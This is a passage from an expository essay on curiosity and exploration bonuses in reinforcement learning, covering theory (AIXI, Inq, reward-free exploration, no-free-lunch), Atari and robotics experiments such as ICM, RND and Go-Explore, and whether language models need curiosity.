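steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and the formula leaves out a constant factor.

This number is polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ as problems get larger. But for a chain of 20 choices, S × A × H⁶ is about 2.6 billion, far more than the million attempts an agent would need by pure luck. The guarantee is better than luck only once chains reach about 40 choices. It covers the worst case over all worlds of a given size, and an agent with a bonus can need far fewer attempts in a particular world, as it does with the door.

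A bonus for untried actions is thus a substitute for planning that would take too much computation. This may be one reason animals evolved something like it. If saving computation were the only reason for curiosity, an agent with unlimited computing power would not need it.

### Why even AIXI can stop exploring too soon

Kolter and Ng's guarantee compares their agent with the ideal Bayesian agent, which may itself never discover the best policy. Suppose, for example, that the second slot machine, B, pays a euro on 90% of pulls if it is good and on 10% if it is bad, and that the agent discounts winnings by a factor of 0.9 per pull. A first pull of B is still worthwhile. If it pays nothing, the probability that B is good falls from 30% to 4.5%. Another pull of B would then cost 46 cents in expected winnings and could add at most 12 cents to expected later winnings, so the agent returns to A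 permanently. If B is good, there is a 10% chance that its first pull pays nothing, and the agent then never discovers its mistake, because playing A reveals nothing about B.

The 1/(1 + n) bonus has the same weakness. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives a theorem that, for every bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is an environment where the agent has a more than 15% chance of staying worse than the true optimum by a fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps. The error in an average of n results shrinks like 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster may vanish while the agent's estimate is still wrong.

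AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a Bayesian agent whose prior covers every environment that a computer program could produce. Like the Algorithmic Prior, this prior favours short programs, giving a weight of 2⁻ᴷ to an environment whose shortest program has K bits. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it, but it models an agent with unlimited computing time.

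Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually do as well, on average over time, as an agent that knew its environment from the start. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal, and extended the result to any prior fixed in advance. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) concludes that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets this standard in every computable environment.

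The prior can do much worse damage than this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy. For example, the policy might be to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy earns about 0.33, while random guessing would earn 0.5. The dogmatic prior gives 99% of its weight to an invented world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after it first deviates. The other 1% is spread over all computable worlds. Deviating is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent follows the policy. While it does, the invented world and the normal one predict the same observations, so no evidence ever reduces the 99%.

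A bad prior does much less harm to a pure predictor than to an agent. Leike and Hutter point out that changing the universal prior changes the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant, because the predictor sees the same sequence whatever it predicts. An agent, however, acts on its beliefs, and its actions determine what evidence it sees. It learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but not the results of actions it never takes.

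In a fully observable world where every state can always be reached, a Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing does approach optimal behaviour. Leike and Hutter also regard the priors they constructed as unnatural, although Orseau's result doesn't need an unnatural prior. And the agent that abandons machine B has made no error by its own standard, since it had good reason to expect the next trial to lose money. An agent therefore needs no curiosity if it only has to do the best it can given its prior, but maximising expected reward isn't enough if it has to eventually find the best policy whatever its prior.

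Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, put approximations of AIXI in small mazes with tiles that dispensed rewards. The agents effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one larger maze, the agent settled at a mediocre dispenser and never found a better one. These agents could plan only six steps ahead, so their failures may be due as much to this short planning as to the flaw Orseau found in the ideal version.

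### Agents that seek information

One fix is to make knowledge the goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defined an agent that needs no teacher or external reward and aims only to explore its world completely. Early versions sought observations they considered improbable. That works in a deterministic world, where an observation can seem improbable only because the agent is ignorant, but the noisy TV problem returns in a world with noise.

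*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore rewards its agent for information gain, as Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had done, but extends the idea from simple counts to all computable worlds. In the first slot-machine example, the agent's 30/70 uncertainty about B is 0.88 bits, and one pull removes all of it. The paper proves that its agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

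In the mazes of Aslanides and colleagues, the agents that sought improbable observations stayed at the reward dispenser because its random rewards remained unpredictable. In one run, the agent rewarded for information gain found the dispenser by step 36, ignored it, and had seen more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It explored well but would be of little use for collecting rewards.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, combined the two aims in the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Most of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI does. At each step it may instead follow an "expedition", a plan of *m* steps chosen to yield as much information as possible. It does so with probability

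min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities for all expeditions, including those already under way, from adding up to more than 1. For expeditions of one, two and three steps, the caps are 1/2, 1/12 and 1/36. Inq never commits itself to a whole expedition. It draws again at every step, so it completes a long one only by repeatedly choosing to go on.

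The proof has three main steps:

1. The prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected gain from every expedition therefore falls to zero, and Inq explores less and less.
2. Inq keeps some chance of completing any expedition that still promises information. The gains can fall to zero only if Inq comes to predict accurately what would happen under every course of action, including those it rarely takes.
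3. With accurate predictions, the action that looks best is the best, so the reward that Inq can expect approaches the highest achievable.

This holds with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided that the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic agent could reach this standard. A randomised agent can, because its chance of exploring can shrink towards zero slowly enough (for example, as 1/*t* at step *t*) that it still explores infinitely often. Unlike a visit count, Inq doesn't depend on returning to the same state. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give the example of a chatbot, which never has exactly the same conversation twice.

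The guarantee is fairly weak. It sets no limit on how long learning takes, and no agent that satisfies it can run on a computer. It also compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation, so an agent that destroys itself on the first step, and can earn no reward afterwards, counts as optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) observes that information-seeking strategies are among the few known ways to learn in general environments, though exploring that thoroughly can be fatal.

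Extra exploration need not come from a reward for information. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failures. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible world at random, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then draws again. Any world with some probability will be drawn at some point, including one where machine B is good. This is enough for the agent's average performance to approach the optimum in all computable environments, though not for Inq's stronger guarantee. Inq did better than Thompson sampling in 20 × 20 mazes and about equally well in 10 × 10 mazes. An agent with a goal may therefore need to explore more than its goal seems to justify, but randomness can provide some of that exploration without curiosity.

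### Exploring before the task arrives

Curiosity has a clearer role when the agent doesn't yet know what its task will be. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent moves around a world with S states and A actions in episodes of H steps, and receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives an arbitrary reward function and must find a policy within ε of the best using only the data it has collected.

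For each state and time step, the algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise, then uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning method to learn a policy for getting there. It collects data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and running it. From the data it estimates how often each action leads to each next state, and it can then plan for any reward function in the same environment. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they can contribute very little to any policy's total reward.

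Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the exploration phase takes about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, after which the data suffice for any number of reward functions. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about H²S²A/ε². Learning a single task with a known reward takes about H²SA/ε², so not knowing the task multiplies the number of episodes by at least the number of states. If each new task would otherwise require fresh data, exploring first starts to save episodes when the agent will face more tasks than its world has states. The threshold is higher for Jin and colleagues' algorithm, which uses about H³ times as many episodes as the lower bound.

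"Reward-free" means only that the environment supplies no reward. Jin and colleagues' algorithm generates S × H rewards itself. They also analyse a simpler algorithm whose reward is 1 in states it has little data on and 0 in the others. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the agent's uncertainty as the reward. All three algorithms replace the missing extrinsic reward with an intrinsic one.

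These results also depend on assumptions about the world. The method of Jin and colleagues needs a list of states short enough to visit one by one. In larger worlds, an agent has to describe states by their features and generalise between them. The 2020 paper on linear function approximation gives an efficient method for worlds in which simple (linear) formulas over the features describe how actions lead to new states. But *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) reports a proof that the number of episodes can grow exponentially with H if the agent can assume only that such a formula describes the long-term value of the best actions. An equally curious agent can need far more episodes in the second case because the assumption gives it less information for generalising.

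### What no learner can do without

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, some such assumption is unavoidable. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example in which you predict each morning, before eating, whether your oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous mornings as evidence. Over three days there are eight possible histories, from tasty every day to never tasty. There are 128 possible prediction rules, because a rule must give one of two answers in each of seven situations (one on the first morning, two on the second and four on the third).

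Every one of these rules has the same record over the eight histories:

| Wrong predictions out of three | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

A rule that predicts tomorrow will be like today does no better across all eight histories than one that predicts the opposite, or one that always predicts "tasty". If the histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

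Wolpert, who proved the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this reading because it treats all histories as equally likely. That amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since past events would then be no evidence about future ones, and nobody has given a good reason to assume it. They accept the more modest conclusion that no learner works from data alone in every possible world. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to expect some patterns rather than others. Many standard methods let the user supply this bias explicitly by choosing a model, and researchers can then prove that a method does well relative to that model.

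A bias is different from an objective, because all 128 rules can share the objective of making as few wrong predictions as possible, and that objective does not distinguish between them. Rewarding the predictor for curiosity would not help either, because there is no progress to reward in a world where the past carries no information about the future.

The agents built on AIXI show that an agent's prior beliefs and its goal can vary independently. Aslanides and colleagues point out that their knowledge-seeking agents differ from the Bayesian reward-seeker only in their utility function, the quantity they maximise, so the agents can start from the same beliefs and pursue different things. The dogmatic AIXI has the usual objective but a ruinous prior. A general learner must have some bias about the world, but it doesn't follow that it must have a goal.

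## What have experiments with curious agents shown?

Kolter and Ng's bonus depends on counting how often an agent has tried each action in each state. In a video game the state is a picture, and exactly the same picture rarely appears twice, so almost every count would be zero or one. Researchers who wanted to test curiosity on games and simulated robots needed another measure of novelty, and many chose a neural network's prediction error. The best-known of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and later work still builds on the same bonuses.

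### Predicting only what matters to the agent

Errors in predicting the picture itself make a poor bonus. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The leaves would trap an agent just as a noisy TV does, although they make no difference to it. Their intrinsic curiosity module (the ICM of Mittal and Gupta's test) tries to leave such details out. After each action it does the following:

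1. An encoder turns the screens before and after the action into two lists of 288 numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model looks at both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve this guess. Leaves don't help with the guess, so the encoder has no reason to describe them.
3. A forward model receives the first list and the action, and predicts the second list.
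4. The bonus is half the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, times a constant.

With only two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) and actual values of (0.6, 0.2) would give a squared distance of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and the bonus would be half that, 0.125, times the constant.

Pathak and colleagues tried the module in a nine-room maze from the shooting game Doom, where the agent got a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. Starting from a room 270 steps away by the best route, an agent that explored by sometimes acting at random never learned to find the vest, while the curious agent learned to find it in every run. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two runs out of three, and an agent curious about raw pixels failed in all of them. When white noise covered 40% of the screen, the agent with the module still got a perfect score from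 the nearer room, but the pixel version struggled. They also replaced the bonus with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the goal, so an arbitrary extra reward wasn't enough. Three runs per condition is very few, though a gap between 0% and 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

They then let the agent play Super Mario Bros. with no extrinsic reward, only curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies on the way. It never got past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent always fell in, so it received no sign that there was something new on the other side.

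The agent's learning carried over only partly to other levels. After further training on level 2, again with curiosity as the only reward, it covered an average distance of 466, compared with 400 for an agent trained only on level 2 for the same amount of time. On level 3, further training reduced the distance from 319 to 98. The agent soon reached a point it couldn't pass, and once everything before that point had become predictable, it received almost no reward and its behaviour deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. Schmidhuber's curious agent was supposed to get bored and move on, but this agent couldn't reach anything it hadn't already learned to predict.

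### Why curiosity alone can earn a high score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, repeated the experiment without extrinsic reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the score only to evaluate the agents. They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because it reveals a lot about the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that gets one point for every step it survives will score well even though it is never rewarded for breaking bricks.

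An agent whose encoder learned as in the curiosity module outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and an agent whose encoder kept its initial random weights did so in 70%. Beating random play is a weak test, but in some games the curious agents scored nearly as well as agents trained on the score itself. In others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they scored worse than random play.

Burda and colleagues suggest that game design partly explains the good results. To keep people interested, designers reward players for reaching new scenes and gradually make the challenges harder, so an agent that seeks novelty also scores points. In Breakout, for example, each hit removes a brick, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict.

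In most games, dying also reduces a curious agent's reward, because it sends the player back to the start, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. The agent therefore learns to stay alive even without an explicit penalty for dying. When curious agents controlled both paddles in a two-player game of Pong, neither was rewarded for winning, and they learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer. Eventually the rallies became too long for the game's emulator to handle, and the colours on the screen began to change at random.

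Curiosity also produced useful behavior in environments that weren't designed as entertainment. A simulated ant robot began to move in a way that looked like walking, and an agent controlling a paddle learned to keep hitting two balls. But Burda and colleagues had no good measure of the ant's exploration, since it could walk in any direction. The Atari results are the broadest evidence for learning from curiosity alone, but the designers of those games had already tied novelty to success.

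### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see their agents get stuck on noise in the games, so they built the noisy TV problem into a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms and a reward only at the goal. Before they added a television, an agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning with both learned and random encoders, although some agents learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training.

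White noise did no harm to the curiosity module in the Doom experiment because the noise had nothing to do with the agent's actions, so the encoder could drop it. In the maze, however, the agent changed the channel itself, and a change of channel is strong evidence of which action it took. Training the encoder to identify actions therefore favors keeping that information, and the forward model then has to predict a random channel.

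*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda and colleagues, 2018) describes very similar behaviour in an ordinary game. An agent with a prediction-error bonus was playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring rooms full of traps. The researchers had set the game to repeat the player's last action at random moments, a common way of stopping agents from memorising a sequence of moves. At the edge of a room, the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it across. It went back and forth between two rooms, where it could keep collecting the bonus indefinitely.

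### Random network distillation

The paper's solution was to ask a question that always has a definite answer. Random network distillation (RND) works as follows:

1. A target network with random weights, which never change, turns the current screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same screen always gives the same list.
2. A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent has seen and learns to reproduce the target's lists.
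3. The bonus is the predictor's squared error on the new screen.

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is small in familiar rooms and large in new ones. The bonus doesn't depend on how predictable the next screen is, because the predictor only processes the current one. If the predictor learned to copy the target even on screens the agent had never seen, the bonus would vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training a predictor on handwritten digits, with many zeros and a few examples of another digit. Its error on that other digit fell only as they added more examples of it.

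The researchers also had to decide whether the agent should count curiosity rewards from beyond "game over". Suppose a player suspects a secret room lies behind a dangerous jump. If future curiosity rewards stopped at death, the jump would look too risky, so the agent also counts novelty it might find in later games. Applying the same rule to the score would be a mistake, because the agent could grab an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and do it again. The agent therefore keeps two estimates of future reward, one for novelty and one for points.

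In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. The RND agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. In the best setting, it usually found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. RND agents trained without the score still consistently found more than half the rooms. Training took 1.97 billion frames, or over a year of continuous play.

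Among the other five games in that study, RND clearly helped in Venture (1,859 points, against 0 without it) and Private Eye (8,666 against 105, though humans average 69,571). It made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! no agent found any positive reward.

The agents also usually failed to solve a puzzle in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the last room is behind two doors. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors closed, even though opening them immediately brings points and something new to look at. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh these rewards. Once the agents had collected the points they could get reliably, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain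 rare in the agents' experience.

### Remembering instead of being curious

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that did far better on the same game without any intrinsic reward. Stanley and Lehman, the critics of objectives, are two of the five authors. The paper attributes the failures of earlier agents to two problems. In detachment, an agent uses up the novelty on the way to a promising place, wanders off to explore elsewhere, and then has no incentive to go back. In derailment, the agent tries to go back, but the random actions it adds in order to explore keep it from getting there.

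Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has been:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse picture, and treats all screens with the same coarse picture as one cell.
2. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
3. It returns to that cell exactly, by loading a saved state of the game.
4. From there it takes random actions, and adds any new cells it reaches to the archive. If it finds a better route to an old cell, such as one with more points, it replaces the old route.
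5. When exploration is over, a neural network trains on the best routes as demonstrations until it can play well even when the game randomly repeats actions.

| Agent in Montezuma's Revenge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 |
| No bonus | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, with cells based on position, room, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

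The last score is above the human world record of 1.2 million. The comparison with RND is not entirely fair, because loading a saved game is a large advantage that a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have.

A test with a simulated robot arm is more informative about curiosity. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. The control used the same cells as Go-Explore but received a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. It never found the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. It got bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, so most of the cells stayed out of reach. Despite the bonus, it had no dependable way to return to the cells from which it could reach new ones. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and the networks trained on those routes succeeded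 in 99% of trials.

Go-Explore still has objectives, since it prefers high-scoring routes and then trains on the game's rewards. Its archive also favours novelty by keeping every new cell, but nobody trains an agent to seek novelty. This explicit memory replaces the intrinsic reward that was meant to produce good exploration.

### Sixty games instead of one

Montezuma's Revenge had become the standard test for exploration, and researchers often adjusted their bonuses until they worked well on it. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested four of these bonuses across 60 games, adding each to the same agent, a strong Atari player called Rainbow. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action some of the time (here 1%, after a higher rate at the start).

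Two of the bonuses were RND and the curiosity module. The other two used pseudo-counts, which extend visit counts to pictures. A model estimates the probability of each screen. If a screen counts as visited *N* times out of *n*, its probability is N/n, and training the model on it once more should raise this to (N + 1)/(n + 1). The agent can therefore calculate *N* from the change in probability. For example, if the probability rises from 9/100 to 10/101, the screen counts as visited nine times. The bonus is 1/√N, here 1/3. It shrinks just slowly enough that the theorem about bonuses that shrink too quickly doesn't apply, at least when the counts are accurate.

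On Montezuma's Revenge, all four bonuses eventually beat ε-greedy exploration. RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, so RND had no advantage over the older pseudo-counts. On the other six games that researchers had classified as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy exploration was clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved a few scores and lowered others by about as much.

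Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two obvious explanations for the bonuses' poor results. They tuned the bonuses on five easier games instead of Montezuma's Revenge, and they trained agents for a billion frames instead of 200 million. Neither changed the overall result, although RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge with longer training. The only method that helped across the suite was NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights and gives no bonus.

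One possible explanation is that Rainbow didn't need a curiosity bonus. It replays surprising experiences more often than ordinary ones, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus to send it back to the same place. Some games were on the "hard" list only because an older, weaker agent failed at them. The results therefore suggest that the benefits of curiosity depend on the agent as well as the game. Most of the 60 games also give frequent points, and there is little reason to expect a bonus to help when ordinary rewards already guide the agent.

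Later bonuses did better on hard games. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses the same prediction error to train the agent's model of the world and to reward its exploration. It beat RND and the curiosity module on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, which is again a selection that favours bonuses.

A more recent experiment suggests that the effect of an exploration bonus also depends on the agent's memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gave the same bonuses to agents with different kinds of memory. In MysteryPath, a grid game with sparse rewards, the bonuses made a clear difference for three newer memory designs but hardly any for two older ones, the GRU and the LSTM. Changing the size of one bonus by a factor of ten did not help the GRU. In a version with penalties, no agent learned anything without a bonus, and the bonuses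 restored learning. A test of one bonus with one agent in one game is therefore weak evidence about curiosity in general.

### Do people follow learning progress?

Almost all of these agents were rewarded for surprise or novelty, while Schmidhuber argued for rewarding learning progress. Pathak and colleagues knew about learning progress but saw no computationally feasible way to measure it in an agent that sees only images. Some of the best evidence on it comes from people, who can choose what to practise and tend to give up on things they can't learn.

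Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, proposes that human curiosity leads people to the activities where they are improving fastest. Such learners would move from easy activities to harder ones without a teacher, and leave impossible ones alone. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) proposes that a separate system in the learner monitors progress, much like the extra network in Schmidhuber's 1991 design.

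In *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Ten and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among learning activities of varying difficulty, including one with no pattern to learn, and then tested which formula best predicted their choices. People used their success rate to avoid activities that were too easy, but the best-fitting formulas also included recent progress.

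Poli and colleagues (2025) found something similar in four-year-olds. The children played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters whenever they liked. They preferred new characters and characters they were making progress with. Those who cared more about progress learned better. An earlier study by Poli and colleagues (2022) had also linked exploration to progress and novelty.

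These studies fit formulas to choices, so they can't establish that the brain computes learning progress as a reward. Someone practising a skill they are improving at might instead expect it to be useful, or enjoy doing well. The results do count against the idea that people only seek surprise, because people would then have preferred the activity without a pattern.

Simulations let researchers vary the reward directly. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz and colleagues (2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in artificial environments with different structures. They measured how many states the agents discovered, how accurate the agents' models became and how evenly the agents visited the states. No single reward was best everywhere, but agents driven by a combination of novelty and information gain always performed close to the best, and they also did well at collecting extrinsic rewards. Belikov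 points out more generally that some intrinsic rewards fail in different ways and could compensate for each other.

### Exploring first and learning the task later

According to the theory, curiosity has its clearest role before an agent knows its task. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for this situation. An agent first spends up to 2 million steps in a simulated body with only an intrinsic reward, then has 100,000 steps to learn a task with an ordinary reward. The bodies are a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, with four tasks each, such as running or reaching for a point. A score of 100% means the agent does as well as one that trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

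None of the eight methods solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40–70%. When the agents received exact positions and angles instead of images, a network with no prior exploration was competitive with most of the curious ones. Prior exploration helped more with images, probably because the agent had learned to interpret what it saw. The most worrying result was that in 9 of the 18 comparisons, performance after learning the task stayed flat or fell as the exploration phase got longer.

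Part of the problem was what the agents kept from the first phase. With the benchmark's methods, they kept a learned way of behaving, and an agent that has learned to seek novelty has to unlearn some of this before it can stand still. An agent can instead keep a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and practise a new task on the model's predictions. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) combined exploration with such a model and came close to the maximum score. It also warned that the environment hardly changes between the benchmark's two phases, which makes the benchmark easier for an agent with a world model.

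*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, by Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), is the broadest comparison so far. It compares 24 intrinsic rewards using the same agent, based on a world-model system called DreamerV3. The rewards fall into three families: curiosity (surprise, uncertainty or learning progress), entropy (visiting states that are rare in past experience) and competency (the ability to produce many distinguishable results). Each reward affected the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. The researchers then trained a separate controller for each task inside the finished model and tested each controller before it had practiced in the real environment.

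On 25 simulated movement tasks, where the agent received measurements of its own body, many of the rewards led to controllers as good as those trained on the task from the start. The game Craftax was much harder. The agent sees only images and has to gather materials and combine them into tools, and making a tool such as a stone pickaxe requires completing a series of earlier stages. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best method reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration on the movement tasks did not help in Craftax.

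Curiosity was the strongest family of rewards overall. Plain prediction error did surprisingly well in Craftax, although an agent trained with the same kind of reward got stuck between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Keller and colleagues suspect that a good world model supplies much of the structure that more elaborate bonuses were meant to add. Across the tasks that combined images with several dependent skills, the best reward was Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. This gives the agent a memory that works on different timescales from the world model's own.

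The agents in this experiment explored and learned a world model without task rewards, but their controllers learned from rewards that the researchers supplied for the task. In Craftax, more practice in imagination could make a controller better at first but worse at learning from real experience afterwards.

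## What do language models, trained on a fixed loss, show about the need for curiosity?

Keller and colleagues' agents had to explore each world before they could learn how it worked. A language model learns from text that people wrote and engineers collected, so it doesn't have to look for its experience. Standard training includes no reward for finding anything new. If such a model still becomes broadly capable, that is strong evidence that a learner can do without curiosity.

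### Why a good first guess can replace exploration

The first stage of training, called pre-training, uses only the prediction loss. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. One widely used method, GRPO, works like this on a maths problem:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
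2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

If one answer out of four is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all four are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. An agent had the same difficulty with the door that opened only after 20 correct choices in a row.

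Pre-training makes this much less of a problem. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with a founder of reinforcement learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the argument that a pre-trained model gets some answers right from the start, which gives later training something to build on. An agent that chooses at random opens the door about once in a million attempts. If it has learned from text to get each choice right 90% of the time, it opens the door about once in eight attempts, with no bonus for exploring.

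The resulting abilities are very broad. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model that helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments, and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI credits years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The training could include an exploration bonus, since companies rarely publish their full reward formulas, but the basic methods don't need one. Rentschler and Roberts's small language model also learned to explore slot machines from reward alone.

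### The loss doesn't choose the data

Delétang and colleagues tested how general a predictor of text can be. They kept each model's parameters fixed and used its predictions to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The model could adapt to a recording only by using earlier parts of the same piece. Chinchilla 70B compressed speech to 16.4% of its original size according to the paper's abstract, or 21.0% according to its results table. The audio format FLAC compressed it less, to 30.3%.

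They also trained a 3.2-million-parameter network on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. It compressed a larger sample of Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size, compared with 23.0% for the general-purpose compressor LZMA2, but it more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. This network and Chinchilla had both learned by lowering the same loss, so the loss alone wasn't enough to produce a general compressor. Chinchilla was much larger and had trained on much more varied text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

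Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 times as much space as the gigabyte it compresses, so it is a very poor compressor if they count toward the file size. Delétang and colleagues mention an alternative called prequential coding, in which the sender and receiver both train the same network from scratch as the data arrive, so the parameters never have to be sent. The file contains only the training program and a code for each piece of data. The length of each code is the network's loss on that piece before training on it. A large network that learns quickly can therefore produce a short file, although this takes a great deal of computation.

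With either method, somebody else has chosen the data. Compression progress could also guide that choice, whereas the loss could not. Suppose a model can pick its next text from the following three (the figures are invented):

| Text | Bits per word before training | Bits per word after training | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nursery rhyme it knows | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A physics textbook | 6 | 4 | 2 |
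| Random words | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If a language model chose its own training texts to keep its loss low, it would keep reading a nursery rhyme it could already predict. A model rewarded for surprise would keep reading random words because they stay unpredictable, just as an agent with the same reward keeps watching a TV that shows random noise. Of the three rewards considered here, only one for improving its predictions would lead the model to choose a textbook it could learn from.

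People currently choose what language models learn from. Writers recorded what they thought was worth recording, and engineers filter the result and pick the problems for post-training. Some of this selection is becoming automatic, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites research that uses compression to guide it, in a review of language models as compressors. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that researchers now understand well how to learn from data, but that generating new data that lead to continued progress is still an open problem. Models trained naively on their own output deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse.

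Language models therefore show that a learner can learn without curiosity when people have already explored for it. They are much weaker evidence about a learner that has to find its own data.

### Does predicting the next token count as a goal?

Richard Sutton, the researcher in Patel's interview, thinks pre-training is the wrong starting point because it has no goal. He follows John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." In pre-training, the model's predictions don't affect the text it receives.

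Sutton also argues that a language model can't learn from its mistakes in normal use, because nothing in the setup defines what the right reply would have been. He concludes that pre-training can't even provide prior knowledge, which has to be an initial belief that later experience can confirm or refute.

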